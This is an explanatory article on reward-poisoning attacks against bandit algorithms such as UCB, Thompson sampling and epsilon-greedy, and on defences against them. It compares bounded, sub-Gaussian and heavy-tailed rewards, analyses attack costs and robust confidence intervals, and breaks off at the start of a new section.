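# Bounded, unbounded and heavy-tailed rewards in bandit algorithms under manipulation

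## What do bandit algorithms assume about rewards and about tampering?

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner picks one of several options in each round and receives a reward from it, but does not find out what rewards the other options would have given. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for the slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of slot machines can find the best one only by paying to play them. The textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) dates the field to a 1933 paper by Thompson. Many websites now use bandit algorithms to choose news articles, advertisements and search results. Since these algorithms learn only from the rewards they receive, someone who alters those rewards can change the algorithms' choices.

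### The bandit problem

A site might recommend one restaurant to each visitor and record a reward of 1 if the visitor books a table and 0 otherwise. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) use restaurant recommendation as one of their motivating examples in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. The site learns faster which restaurants are best if it tries new ones, but some visitors will have disappointing dinners as a result.

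Each restaurant is an arm. In a stochastic bandit, the rewards of arm i are independent draws from a fixed distribution with mean μᵢ, which the learner does not know. Suppose that a noodle bar has a mean of 0.6, a pizzeria 0.5 and a steakhouse 0.3. The gap Δᵢ of an arm is the best arm's mean minus its own, so the pizzeria has a gap of 0.1 and the steakhouse a gap of 0.3. Regret is the expected true reward that the learner loses by not always choosing the best arm. If Nᵢ(T) stands for the number of times the learner has chosen arm i after T rounds, then

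regret after T rounds = Σᵢ Δᵢ · E[Nᵢ(T)].

If a site recommends the pizzeria 800 times and the steakhouse 100 times over 10,000 visits, its regret is 800 × 0.1 + 100 × 0.3 = 110 bookings. A site that settles on the pizzeria for good loses 0.1 bookings per visit, so its regret is linear in T, which bandit algorithms are designed to avoid.

Always choosing the arm with the best average so far can lead to that failure, because a few unlucky visits may cause the site to stop recommending the noodle bar before collecting much data on it. The algorithm therefore has to keep exploring, and three methods of doing so recur throughout the literature on manipulation.

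Epsilon-greedy picks an arm uniformly at random with a small probability, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward. Epsilon usually denotes this probability, but the symbol ε has a different meaning below. According to the survey *Online Learning* (2018), a constant probability of exploring makes regret grow linearly, so practical versions reduce the probability over time. A common schedule explores with probability cK/t in round t, capped at 1, where K is the number of arms and c is a constant. With three arms and c = 10, the algorithm explores about 200 times in the first 10,000 rounds.

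UCB (upper confidence bound) adds to each arm's average a confidence width that shrinks as observations accumulate, and picks the arm with the largest sum. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) presents it as the model case of "optimism in the face of uncertainty". For rewards between 0 and 1, *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the width √(8 log t / Nᵢ), with the natural logarithm. In an example without the steakhouse, the site has shown the noodle bar 700 times, with an average of 0.6, and the pizzeria 300 times, with an average of 0.5. In round 1,001 the widths are 0.28 and 0.43 and the sums are 0.88 and 0.93, so UCB shows the pizzeria even though its average is lower.

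Thompson sampling, also called posterior sampling, keeps a probability distribution over each arm's unknown mean and updates it with every reward. In each round it draws one value from each distribution and picks the arm with the largest draw. An arm with few observations has a wide distribution, so its draw is sometimes the largest and the algorithm tries it again. Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy both randomise their choices, whereas past data determine UCB's next choice except when arms tie.

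### Three classes of reward

The UCB confidence width given above assumes that rewards lie in [0, 1]. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) instead uses 3σ√(log t / Nᵢ), where σ measures how widely the rewards scatter, to allow rewards that aren't confined to a fixed interval. The learner has to know σ in advance. Theorists mostly work with three classes of reward, each wider than the last.

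Bounded rewards lie in a known interval, usually 0 to 1. Clicks and bookings are the simplest examples, and star ratings can be rescaled to fit.

Sub-Gaussian rewards may take any value, but their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with scale σ. The exact condition, for a reward X with mean μ, is

log E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ σ²λ²/2 for every real λ.

The sub-Gaussian assumption implies that X exceeds its mean by x or more with probability at most exp(−x²/(2σ²)). At x = 10σ, this bound is about 2 in 10²². The standard example is ordinary measurement noise. A thermometer that is usually right to within half a degree can be off by five degrees, but hardly ever is.

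Heavy-tailed rewards come with a much weaker promise. The learner may assume only that a moment of order 1+ε is finite, for some ε between 0 and 1, and that it knows a bound u on this moment:

E[|X|^(1+ε)] ≤ u.

This amounts to a finite variance when ε = 1, but with a smaller ε the variance may be infinite, although the mean still exists. Financial returns are the usual example, since a share price can move in one day by many times its typical daily change, far more often than under a normal distribution. The restaurant site would see similar rewards if it counted the money each recommendation brings in, because one wedding party can spend more than hundreds of couples having dinner. If we know only that the variance is at most σ², Chebyshev's inequality gives a probability of at most 1 in 100 that a reward lies ten σ or more from its mean, compared with the 2 in 10²² above. The plain average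 is then much less reliable, so learners for this class use other estimators instead.

*Bandits with heavy tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2012) covers bounded, sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed rewards, and under its definitions each class contains the one before it. Every reward in [0, 1] is sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2, by Hoeffding's lemma. A sub-Gaussian reward has a variance of at most σ², so it has a finite moment of every order 1+ε up to 2, which places it in the heavy-tailed class. The reverse inclusions do not hold. A normally distributed reward is sub-Gaussian but unbounded. A reward that exceeds x with probability x^(−1.5), for every x above 1, has a mean of 3 and an infinite variance, so it belongs to the heavy-tailed class for ε below 0.5 but is not sub-Gaussian for any σ. "Heavy-tailed" in this literature thus means that the learner assumes little about the rewards, which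 may still be bounded or sub-Gaussian.

For the last definition, some papers bound the raw moment, as in the formula above, and others bound the moment of X − μ, the distance from the mean. Basu, Maillard and Mathieu (2022), in *Bandits Corrupted by Nature*, prefer to bound the variance because a bound on the raw moment already gives some information about how large the gaps can be.

### What an attacker may do

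Tampering adds a step to each round. After the chosen arm produces a clean reward, the attacker may change it, and the learner sees only the result, called the observed reward. In advertising, a bot can repeatedly trigger a competitor's ad without clicking on it to make the ad look unattractive. Jun and colleagues consider a more technical route. Large systems record choices and rewards in separate places and join them later, and an intruder can tamper with the data when they are joined.

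The attacker usually wants the learner to choose a particular inferior arm, called the target arm, in almost every round. Jun and colleagues count an attack as successful if the learner chooses the target arm in all but a vanishing share of the T rounds, while Rangi and colleagues require only that regret grow linearly with T. An attack that meets the first criterion also meets the second, because each choice of an inferior arm adds at least a fixed positive amount to regret.

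Attackers differ in what they know when they act. A strong attacker sees the chosen arm and its clean reward before altering the reward. A weak attacker must choose the alteration for every arm before the learner draws one. In the protocol of Lykouris and colleagues, the weak attacker still knows the clean rewards of all arms in the current round and the probability that the learner will choose each. But Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call this attacker "medium" and reserve "weak" for one who ignores the learner's behaviour altogether. They also call an alteration made before the draw "corruption" and one made after it an "attack".

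The order matters because an attacker who sees the chosen arm before acting can tamper with fewer rewards. Suppose an attacker wants to erase the noodle bar's bookings, and a randomising site shows the noodle bar in 200 of 10,000 rounds. A strong attacker waits for those 200 rounds and erases about 120 bookings. A weak attacker cannot tell when the noodle bar will be shown, so to get the same effect he has to erase its potential booking in every round. That takes about 6,000 erasures, and the usual measure of corruption counts them all. The strong attacker loses this advantage against UCB because, as Lykouris and colleagues observe, an attacker who knows a deterministic rule and the data can work out the next arm in advance.

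Researchers disagree about which attacker is realistic. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024) argues for the strong attacker, because a malicious user sees the recommendation before deciding what feedback to give. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that nobody can overwrite the ratings of thousands of real customers. Their attacker leaves real ratings unchanged and uses fake accounts to add ratings for any restaurant he chooses. Both points seem right about different systems, though a malicious user who sees the recommendation first still controls only his own visits.

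A model also has to limit how much the attacker can do, and there are several ways to count.

The corruption budget C caps the total absolute change to rewards over all rounds. For a strong attacker, the total counts changes to the rewards of the chosen arms. For a weak attacker, it counts the largest change to any arm in each round, whether or not the learner then chooses that arm. Some algorithms take C as an input, and others must run without it.

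Another limit applies to the number of altered rounds, regardless of the size of each change. This number can differ widely from the total amount of change. A thousand changes of 0.01 add up to only 10, while a single change from 0 to 1,000,000 amounts to a million. If clean and observed rewards both lie in [0, 1], no change exceeds 1, so the total amount can't exceed the number of altered rounds. The attacker studied by Zeng and colleagues doesn't alter rewards, so they count fake ratings instead and also add up how far each one lies from its arm's true mean.

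The contamination fraction α goes back to Peter Huber's work in robust statistics. In each round, with probability α, a draw from an arbitrary distribution replaces the clean reward. Basu and colleagues, who write ε for this fraction, require it to be below one half but put no limit on the size of the replacements. In their model, the contaminated rounds are chosen at random, regardless of what the learner has done so far. The number of altered rounds grows in proportion to T, so at α = 0.01 it is about 100 in 10,000 rounds and about 10,000 in a million. Results about a corruption budget C, by contrast, are of interest mainly when C is small compared with T.

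A cap on total tampering can hold with certainty or only on average. Lykouris and colleagues require the total to stay within C in every possible course of events, while many results about attacks give the expected total. If an attacker's total is 1,000 with probability 1% and otherwise zero, the expected total is 10, but a cap that holds with certainty must be at least 1,000. Rangi and colleagues warn against comparing the two kinds of bound directly, and they use Markov's inequality to convert between them. If the expected total is B, the chance that the actual total reaches kB is at most 1/k.

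Tampering also makes the word "regret" ambiguous, because regret can be calculated from the clean rewards or from the altered ones the learner observes. The better choice depends on what the tampering represents. A fake restaurant review doesn't change the food, so regret should be measured on clean rewards. Building work next door, which Lykouris and colleagues also treat as a corruption, does make the meal less pleasant, and they define regret on the altered rewards. Under their corruption budget C, the two versions differ by at most 2C, since the alterations can shift the best arm's total and the learner's total by at most C each. When contamination has no size limit, the altered rewards may not have a finite mean, so Basu and colleagues measure regret on clean rewards. Below, regret means regret on the true, clean rewards unless stated otherwise.

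### The clean distribution and the permitted range

Papers often use "bounded" for two different assumptions, one about the distribution of clean rewards and the other about the values an altered reward may take. A result can depend on either, and specifying one does not determine the other. A corruption budget limits the total corruption, but if altered rewards have no fixed range, an attacker with a large budget can still use all of it on one enormous value.

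The table gives the four combinations, with sub-Gaussian and heavy-tailed rewards both under "unbounded".

| | Altered rewards must lie in a known range | Altered rewards may take any value |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean rewards bounded** | Bookings recorded as 0 or 1, which a bot can fake only as 0 or 1. Lykouris and colleagues; Rangi and colleagues | Ratings between 0 and 1 in a database that accepts any number an intruder enters. Wang and colleagues |
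| **Clean rewards unbounded** | Money spent per visit, where fake accounts can report bills only up to a fixed limit. Zeng and colleagues | Noisy sensor readings that an intruder intercepts and rewrites at will. Jun and colleagues; Basu and colleagues |

In the lower left cell, the limit applies only to the attacker's entries, and genuine rewards keep their full spread. Zeng and colleagues chose this combination because a platform would filter out or flag an absurd rating. The lower right cell has no such limit, so large tampering can occur alongside widely spread genuine rewards. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) studies rewards that depend linearly on known features of each option. It assumes a corruption budget C and, separately, noise with a bounded moment of order 1+ε.

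The upper two cells are more similar than they look, because a learner that knows clean rewards lie in [0, 1] can clip what it observes, reading any value above 1 as 1 and any value below 0 as 0. Clipping leaves clean rewards unchanged and moves any altered reward outside that range closer to the clean value it replaced. If an intruder changes a reward to a million, the learner reads it as 1, so the tampering changes the reward it uses in that round by at most 1. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, make the same observation for clean observations between −2 and 2, where clipping limits the effective change in any round to 4, however large the actual change.

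When clean rewards are unbounded, any cut-off that stops the attacker's extreme values also cuts off some genuine ones, and the learner often cannot tell the two apart. Basu and colleagues give an example from beekeeping, where the reward of a treatment against varroa mites is the number of dead mites that the keeper counts by hand. For an average count of about 100, a simple Poisson model predicts a standard deviation of 10, but the field data they cite show one above 200. Some of that spread may come from miscounting and some from real variation in mite deaths, and they concede that the two are hard to separate.

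## What do concentration bounds still guarantee when data are altered?

A concentration bound limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to lie from the true mean. Bandit algorithms use such bounds to set their confidence widths, and the usual proofs of low regret need the averages to stay within those widths of the true means. Tampering adds an error that the bounds do not cover, and the size of this error depends on how often the learner still chooses the altered arm.

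### Hoeffding's inequality and the regret proof

The standard bound for bounded rewards is Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent rewards lie in [0, 1] and have mean μ, then for every x above 0

P(|average − μ| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−2nx²).

For rewards in a general interval [a, b], the exponent is divided by (b − a)², as in *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem* (2019). For rewards in [0, 1], setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for x gives a width of √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), which the error exceeds with probability at most δ. With 100 rewards and δ = 5%, the width is √(ln 40/200), or about 0.136. If the noodle bar averages 0.6 over 100 visits, its true mean lies between 0.464 and 0.736 with 95% confidence. Halving the width takes four times as many visits.

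The sub-Gaussian form has the scale σ in place of the range:

P(|average − μ| ≥ x) ≤ 2 exp(−nx²/(2σ²)).

With σ = 1/2, this is the same bound as for rewards in [0, 1], so without tampering the width is the same whether the rewards are bounded or only sub-Gaussian with that scale.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, use these bounds to prove that UCB has low regret. One version of their algorithm has the width √(2 ln t / n) in round t, half the width quoted earlier from Rangi and colleagues. Suppose that this algorithm chooses an inferior arm i in round t. Then at least one of three things must be true:

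- The best arm's average lies below its mean by at least its width.
- Arm i's average lies above its mean by more than its width.
- The learner has pulled arm i fewer than 8 ln T / Δᵢ² times.

To see why, assume all three are false. The best arm's average plus its width then exceeds its true mean μ*. Arm i's average plus its width is at most μᵢ plus two widths, and after 8 ln T / Δᵢ² pulls, two widths equal at most Δᵢ. The total for arm i is therefore at most μᵢ + Δᵢ = μ*, so UCB would have ranked the best arm above arm i.

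Without tampering, each of the two errors in the averages has a probability of at most 1/t³ in round t. Summed over all rounds, these errors add only a small constant to the expected number of pulls. The learner therefore pulls arm i at most about 8 ln T / Δᵢ² times on average, which adds at most about 8 ln T / Δᵢ to its expected regret. For the pizzeria, where the gap is 0.1, the limit is about 7,400 pulls in 10,000 rounds and about 11,050 in a million.

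### Why the clean averages stay reliable

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a fixed number of rewards, but in a bandit algorithm the number of times an arm is pulled depends on that arm's average reward so far. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) calls this the "delicate point" of the UCB proof. If an arm's early rewards are unluckily low, it gets fewer pulls and its average tends to stay low, while lucky early rewards lead to more pulls, which correct the average.

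The usual solution is to imagine that each arm has a list of clean rewards, drawn before the first round, and that each pull reveals the next entry. The arm's clean average after n pulls is then the average of the first n entries. If the bound holds for every n at once, it also holds for whichever n the learner reaches. A union bound provides this, since the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. With three arms and 10,000 rounds, there are 30,000 combinations of arm and pull count. Allowing each combination an error probability of 0.05/30,000 keeps the total at or below 5%, but raises the width at n = 100 from 0.136 to 0.265.

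Jun and colleagues avoid fixing the number of rounds in advance by allowing an error probability proportional to 1/n² after n pulls, which has a finite sum over all n. In the same example their width is 0.269, only slightly more than for 10,000 rounds. *lil' UCB* (2013) gives a tighter bound for long samples, in which n appears only as the logarithm of a logarithm.

The same argument covers an attacker who sees the rewards. He can influence how far down each list the learner reads and falsify what the learner sees, but he cannot change the entries themselves. Since the bound holds for all pull counts at once, it would hold even if he had read every list before the first round. Jun and colleagues can therefore apply it to the averages of the pre-attack rewards, which they track separately from the averages the learner sees. The argument requires that every pull count toward the pre-attack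 average. If an attacker could delete low rewards from the record, the remaining ones would no longer be the first n entries of the list.

Hoeffding's inequality also has a version for data gathered adaptively, which *Logarithmic Regret for Unconstrained Submodular Maximization Stochastic Bandit* (2024) uses. It requires each new error to have mean zero and sub-Gaussian tails given everything that has happened so far. Clean rewards meet this condition because the learner chooses an arm, or a probability for each arm, before the reward is drawn. Altering the rewards generally violates it, because an attacker who lowers a reward gives its error a negative mean.

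### The error that tampering adds

Let nᵢ be the number of pulls of arm i, and let Cᵢ be the sum of the absolute alterations made on those pulls. Each observed reward is a clean reward plus an alteration, so the same is true of the averages:

observed average − μᵢ = (clean average − μᵢ) + (sum of alterations)/nᵢ.

The clean part stays within the confidence width with high probability, and the other part is at most Cᵢ/nᵢ in absolute value. Hence

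|observed average − μᵢ| ≤ clean width + Cᵢ/nᵢ.

Lykouris and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both build their guarantees on this split.

The term Cᵢ/nᵢ follows from arithmetic and holds with certainty, so a learner who accepts a lower level of confidence gets a smaller clean width but the same Cᵢ/nᵢ. Random errors partly cancel, whereas an attacker can push every reward in the same direction. In 100 visits to the noodle bar, chance alone typically moves the number of bookings about 5 away from 60, while an attacker who erases ten bookings lowers it by exactly ten.

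Even if the observed rewards stay in [0, 1], Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to them, because they are still not independent draws with mean μ. The bounded range does limit the effect of each alteration. The table compares the 95% width for a single arm and pull count with the effect of one altered reward.

| Pulls of the arm | Clean width | Shift if one reward changes by 1 | Shift if one reward falls by 50 |
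|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.429 | 0.1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |

At 100 pulls, an attacker who must keep rewards within the range has to alter at least 14 of them to move the average by more than the clean width. Without that restriction, lowering a single reward by 50 moves the average by 0.5, almost four times that width. If clean rewards are bounded, clipping reduces this shift to at most 0.01.

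Randomisation can make the added error much smaller when the attacker is weak, meaning that it must alter rewards before the learner randomly chooses an arm. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) analyses a learner that fixes the probability of each arm for a long block of rounds. Suppose that a block has 10,000 rounds, that the learner chooses the noodle bar with probability 2% in each, and that the attacker alters the noodle bar's potential rewards by a total of 100. Only about 2% of that total falls on the roughly 200 rounds in which the learner chooses the noodle bar, so the expected shift in its average reward is about 2/200, or 0.01. The paper's bound allows a shift of 0.02 plus a term for random variation. A strong attacker, which sees each choice before altering the reward, could apply all 100 to those 200 rounds and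 shift the average by 0.5.

### How an arm gets starved

Someone who sampled every restaurant equally often could wait for the effect of a limited amount of tampering to fade. The shift in the average from a fixed total of alterations shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the clean width shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. After about 1,360 pulls, a total reduction of 50 therefore shifts the average by less than the clean width.

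The regret proof relies on the best arm's observed average rarely falling below its true mean by more than the confidence width. An attacker can cause such a drop deliberately, and the proof then fails. Because a bandit algorithm does not sample all arms equally, it responds to the drop by turning to other arms. The best arm's pull count then stops growing, so Cᵢ/nᵢ stops shrinking for that arm.

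Suppose a site has only the noodle bar and the pizzeria, has shown each 100 times, and uses UCB with the width √(2 ln t / n). The site does not clip rewards, and an intruder lowers one noodle bar reward by 50. The noodle bar's average drops from 0.6 to 0.1, below the pizzeria's 0.5. If clean rewards stay close to their means, UCB returns to the noodle bar around round 14,000, by which time the site has lost about 1,400 bookings. From then on, fresh rewards raise the noodle bar's average and the site recovers. If the intruder had lowered the reward by 100 instead, the average would have dropped to −0.4 and UCB would not have returned for about 4 × 10¹⁷ rounds.

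The difference is so large because UCB's width grows only with the square root of ln t. If an arm has n pulls and its average is d below the preferred arm's, UCB does not return to it before round exp(nd²/2). In this example, doubling the alteration raises d from 0.4 to 0.9, which raises the exponent from 8 to 40.5.

An attacker who must keep rewards in [0, 1] can also make an algorithm pull an arm only rarely, but he has to keep altering its rewards. If he erases every noodle bar booking from the start, UCB still shows the noodle bar about 62 times in the first 10,000 rounds and about 108 times in the first million. Its average stays at zero throughout because the number of alterations grows in proportion to the number of pulls.

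Jun and colleagues simulated this effect with normally distributed rewards and no limit on the attacker's values. Over ten million rounds, UCB chose the better of two arms only twice under attack, whereas without an attack it chose the worse arm only 156 times. Most of the tampering happened early, because the first alterations lowered the better arm's average so much that UCB didn't choose it again for a very long time.

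*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) proves a limit on how often UCB pulls each non-target arm under an attack that lowers an arm's average further each time UCB returns to it. With high probability, UCB pulls each of these arms at most 15 times in ten million rounds and at most 19 times in 10¹⁴ rounds. The total alteration that such attacks need grows very slowly with the number of rounds, T.

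Active arm elimination pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another's. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting on the order of log T early rounds is enough to make it drop the best arm permanently.

Epsilon-greedy keeps exploring every arm, but less and less often. With three arms and the schedule described earlier (c = 10), each arm gets about 68 exploratory pulls in 10,000 rounds and about 114 in a million. If an attacker has lowered the noodle bar's rewards by a total of 50, the shift in its average reward falls only from 0.74 to 0.44 between those two points. The noodle bar would need 500 pulls to reduce the shift to 0.1, the gap between it and the pizzeria, and exploration alone would take more than 10²² rounds to provide them.

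Making the learner pull every arm more often helps only if the total amount of tampering is fixed. If the attacker instead lowers every noodle bar reward by 0.15, the average settles near 0.45 no matter how many visits the site collects. After 10,000 visits, the ordinary 95% interval is narrow, from about 0.436 to 0.464, but centered on the wrong value.

### Widening the interval

If the learner knows an upper limit C on the total alteration, it can allow for the worst case by using the width

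clean width + C/nᵢ.

Since Cᵢ is at most C, the wider interval again contains the true mean with the original probability. In the example with one reduction of 50, the noodle bar's average is 0.1 after 100 visits and the extra term is 50/100 = 0.5, so the interval's upper end is 0.6 plus the clean width, as it would have been without tampering. Lykouris and colleagues propose this interval for weak attackers, and Wang and colleagues show that it also works against strong ones. The error splits into clean error and alteration regardless of what the attacker knew when acting.

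With the wider interval, the regret proof works again because the best arm's upper limit is rarely below its true mean, and an inferior arm's average rarely exceeds its true mean by more than the interval's width. However, the learner needs more pulls to tell two arms apart. In Wang and colleagues' arm-elimination proof, the corruption adds at most 8C/Δᵢ pulls of an inferior arm, or 4,000 pulls for C = 50 and a gap of 0.1. Each of those pulls adds Δᵢ to the regret, so the added regret per arm is at most 8C, whatever the gap.

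The term C/nᵢ is the same for one change of 50 as for fifty changes of 1, whether or not clean rewards are bounded. If they are bounded, clipping can make the relevant C much smaller. For example, a learner who knows that all clean rewards lie in [0, 1] and that at most one reward is false can clip rewards to that range and use C = 1, so the term is 1/nᵢ. Without clipping, no finite C would be safe unless something else limited the size of the false reward.

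The method also depends heavily on choosing C well. Wang and colleagues warn that regret may become linear if the actual tampering exceeds the C the learner allowed for. But setting C very high also increases regret. With C = 1,000, the extra term alone is larger than a gap of 0.1 until an arm has been pulled 10,000 times, and Lykouris and colleagues note that the learner incurs regret proportional to C even when nobody tampers.

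### Widths estimated from the data

The Hoeffding width depends only on the pull count and on a range or scale known in advance, so an attacker cannot change it by altering the size of the rewards. Some algorithms instead estimate how much the rewards vary, in order to get narrower intervals for arms with little variation. They rely on the empirical Bernstein inequality. For a single average of rewards in [0, 1], the width given in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) becomes

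√(2V ln(3/δ)/n) + 3 ln(3/δ)/n,

where V is the sample variance. *PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (2010) proves a version that holds for all sample sizes up to a given limit at once, as a bandit algorithm needs. The gain can be considerable. If 3% of visitors click on an advertisement, V is about 0.029, whereas Hoeffding's inequality in effect assumes the largest possible value of 0.25. After 1,000 displays, the 95% width is 0.028 instead of 0.043.

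The empirical Bernstein width depends on V, the variance of the observed rewards, so an attacker can change the width as well as the average. Suppose an advertisement with a true click rate of 10% has received 100 clicks in 1,000 displays. Its empirical Bernstein width is 0.039. If an attacker erases 38 clicks, the average falls to 0.062 and the width shrinks to 0.034. The upper end of the interval is then 0.096, below the true rate. It would have been 0.101 with the original width and 0.105 with the Hoeffding width, so the interval misses the true rate here because the attack also lowered the variance estimate.

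When false values may lie outside the range and the learner does not clip them, the width depends on how a given total alteration is spread across the rewards. Lowering each of 100 rewards by 0.5 lowers their average by 0.5 and leaves V unchanged. Lowering a single reward by 50 lowers the average by the same amount but raises V to about 25. If one of the pizzeria's rewards is lowered this way after 100 visits, its average falls from 0.5 to 0, but its average plus its width rises from about 0.77 to about 1.55. A UCB rule based on this width would then show the pizzeria more often because its reward had been lowered.

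Adding C/nᵢ to an empirical Bernstein width is therefore not enough, because the alterations may also have lowered V and made the rest of the width too small. If clean and observed rewards both lie in [0, 1], a learner who knows C can correct for this by adding 2C/nᵢ to V before computing the width, and then adding C/nᵢ to the result. This works because changing one reward by δ changes V by at most 2δ/nᵢ, so alterations totalling C can lower V by at most 2C/nᵢ. In the advertising example with C = 38, the correction raises V from 0.058 to 0.134, which is above the clean value of 0.09.

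## How much does it cost to mislead a standard algorithm?

To make UCB settle on an inferior arm over T rounds, an attacker must keep the best arm's index (its average reward plus its confidence width) below the inferior arm's until the last round. If altered rewards can take any value, one large alteration can be enough, and its size grows only with the square root of log T. If altered rewards must stay between 0 and 1, UCB keeps returning to the best arm, and the attacker must alter that arm's rewards a number of times proportional to log T.

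### Unbounded alterations against UCB

Suppose the noodle bar (mean 0.6) and the pizzeria (mean 0.5) are the only restaurants, and the pizzeria is the target. The site uses the width from Jun and colleagues, 3σ√(ln t / n) after n pulls, with σ = 1/2. Under a successful attack, UCB pulls the pizzeria in nearly every round, so the pizzeria's width becomes negligible and its index stays near 0.5.

The noodle bar stays out until round T if its average is at least 3σ√(ln T / n) below 0.5. Its clean average is about Δ = 0.1 above 0.5, so the attacker has to remove both amounts from the average. Multiplying by n gives the total alteration:

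cost after n pulls = nΔ + 3σ√(n ln T).

Both terms grow with n, so the total reduction in reward that the attacker needs is smallest after a single pull. For T = 10⁶, it is 0.1 + 1.5 × 3.72, or about 5.7. This assumes that the first reward is near its mean, but a reduction of 6.1 is enough even if the first visitor booked a table. After the attack, the site never shows the noodle bar again and loses about 100,000 bookings.

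Raising the pizzeria's rewards instead would take far more manipulation in total because, as Jun and colleagues point out, the attacker would have to alter the reward in almost every round.

Jun and colleagues' attack does not require knowing the means or T. Each time UCB pulls a non-target arm, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put that arm's average a fixed margin Δ₀ below a cautious estimate of the target's mean. UCB pulls the arm again only once the arm's confidence width exceeds the margin, which limits it to about 9σ² ln T / Δ₀² pulls in T rounds. The attacker lowers the reward by about Δ + Δ₀ per pull, so with a margin of about σ the total cost is of order log T. In the example, a margin of 0.5 allows at most 126 pulls, for a total cost of about 76 plus an allowance for errors in the attacker's estimates.

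A larger margin increases the attack cost per pull but reduces the number of pulls. An attacker who knows T can set the margin at 3σ√(ln T), which no width exceeds before round T, and the attack is then roughly the single alteration described above. Jun and colleagues had already noticed that this reduces the cost to order √(log T). They left open whether an attacker who does not know T could do as well.

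*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020), a later version of the UCB paper described earlier, settles the question with a margin of 3σ·exp(N), where N is the number of times UCB has pulled the arm. The margin grows by a factor of about 2.7 with each pull and reaches 3σ√(ln T) after ½ ln ln T pulls, which is enough to keep UCB from pulling the arm again before round T. For every T between about 1,600 and 5 × 10²³, ½ ln ln T rounds up to 2, so in practice UCB pulls each non-target arm at most twice. The cost per arm is of order σ√(log T) plus the gap, up to factors of order log log T.

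Zuo also proves that an attacker cannot succeed at a much lower cost. With two arms and normally distributed rewards, if the attack cost is less than Δ + 0.22σ√(log T − 1) and T is large, UCB pulls the better arm more than T/26 times with probability 0.9. The proof uses the last round in which UCB chooses the target. If UCB has pulled the better arm at most T/26 times, the target has at least 25 times as many pulls, so its width is at most a fifth of the better arm's. For UCB to choose the target anyway, the attacker must have cancelled the gap and part of the better arm's width. The minimum cost of doing so has the same form as the cost formula above and is again smallest when the better arm has been pulled once.

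This lower bound applies to the stricter definition of success, in which the algorithm pulls the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. By itself, it does not rule out causing linear regret with less manipulation, since UCB could pull the better arm in one round out of 20 and still lose a fixed amount per round on average.

### Thompson sampling and epsilon-greedy

The random draws in Thompson sampling have much the same effect as a confidence width. In the version Zuo attacks, the learner draws each arm's value from a normal distribution around the arm's average, with variance 1/n after n pulls. Over T rounds, the draws rarely differ from the average by more than a multiple of √(log T), so the attacker needs a margin of that order. If the margin again grows exponentially with the number of pulls, the total manipulation stays at order √(log T) per arm, up to the same small factors.

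The matching lower bound shows that an attacker who alters rewards by at most Δ + 0.1√(log T) in total fails with probability about 0.8 when T is large, because the learner pulls the better arm more than T/10 times. With so little tampering, the better arm is still drawn with probability at least T^(−0.1) in each round, which is about 1 in 4 for T = 10⁶. For large T, it therefore gets at least T^0.8 pulls by round T/2. The alteration then hardly affects the arm's average reward, because it is spread over so many pulls.

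Zuo simulated two arms with normally distributed rewards over a million rounds. The table gives the average total alteration for the smallest and largest values of σ and of the gap.

| σ | Gap | UCB, attack of Jun and colleagues | UCB, Zuo's attack | Thompson sampling, Zuo's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 23.6 | 1.3 | 13.0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 247.3 | 3.6 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 239.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
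| 2 | 2 | 475.5 | 31.0 | 26.7 |

The older attack has to offset the gap between the arms' rewards on many pulls, whereas Zuo's has to do so at most twice. Misleading Thompson sampling takes a larger total change to the rewards than misleading UCB when rewards vary little, and a smaller one when they vary a lot. This is because UCB's confidence width is proportional to σ, while the spread of the draws in this version of Thompson sampling does not depend on σ.

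Against epsilon-greedy, making one large early alteration instead of many small ones doesn't reduce the total the attacker has to remove, because random exploration keeps adding clean rewards with a mean of 0.6 to the noodle bar's record. With two arms and c = 10 in the schedule described earlier, the noodle bar gets about 118 exploratory pulls in a million rounds. To keep its average below the pizzeria's, the attacker has to remove 0.1 for each of these pulls, or about 12 in total, plus a margin for chance.

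In general the cost is of order Δ log T. Jun and colleagues give an attack that achieves it, with an additional term of order σ√(log T) for each arm. Zuo proves that, for large T, an attack that costs at most cΔ log T / 6 fails with probability 0.8, meaning that the learner pulls the better arm more than T/4 times. In a simulation by Jun and colleagues with a gap of 0.1, σ = 0.1 and exploration probability 1/t, the attack made epsilon-greedy choose the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds, compared with 6 without the attack.

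### Observed rewards between 0 and 1

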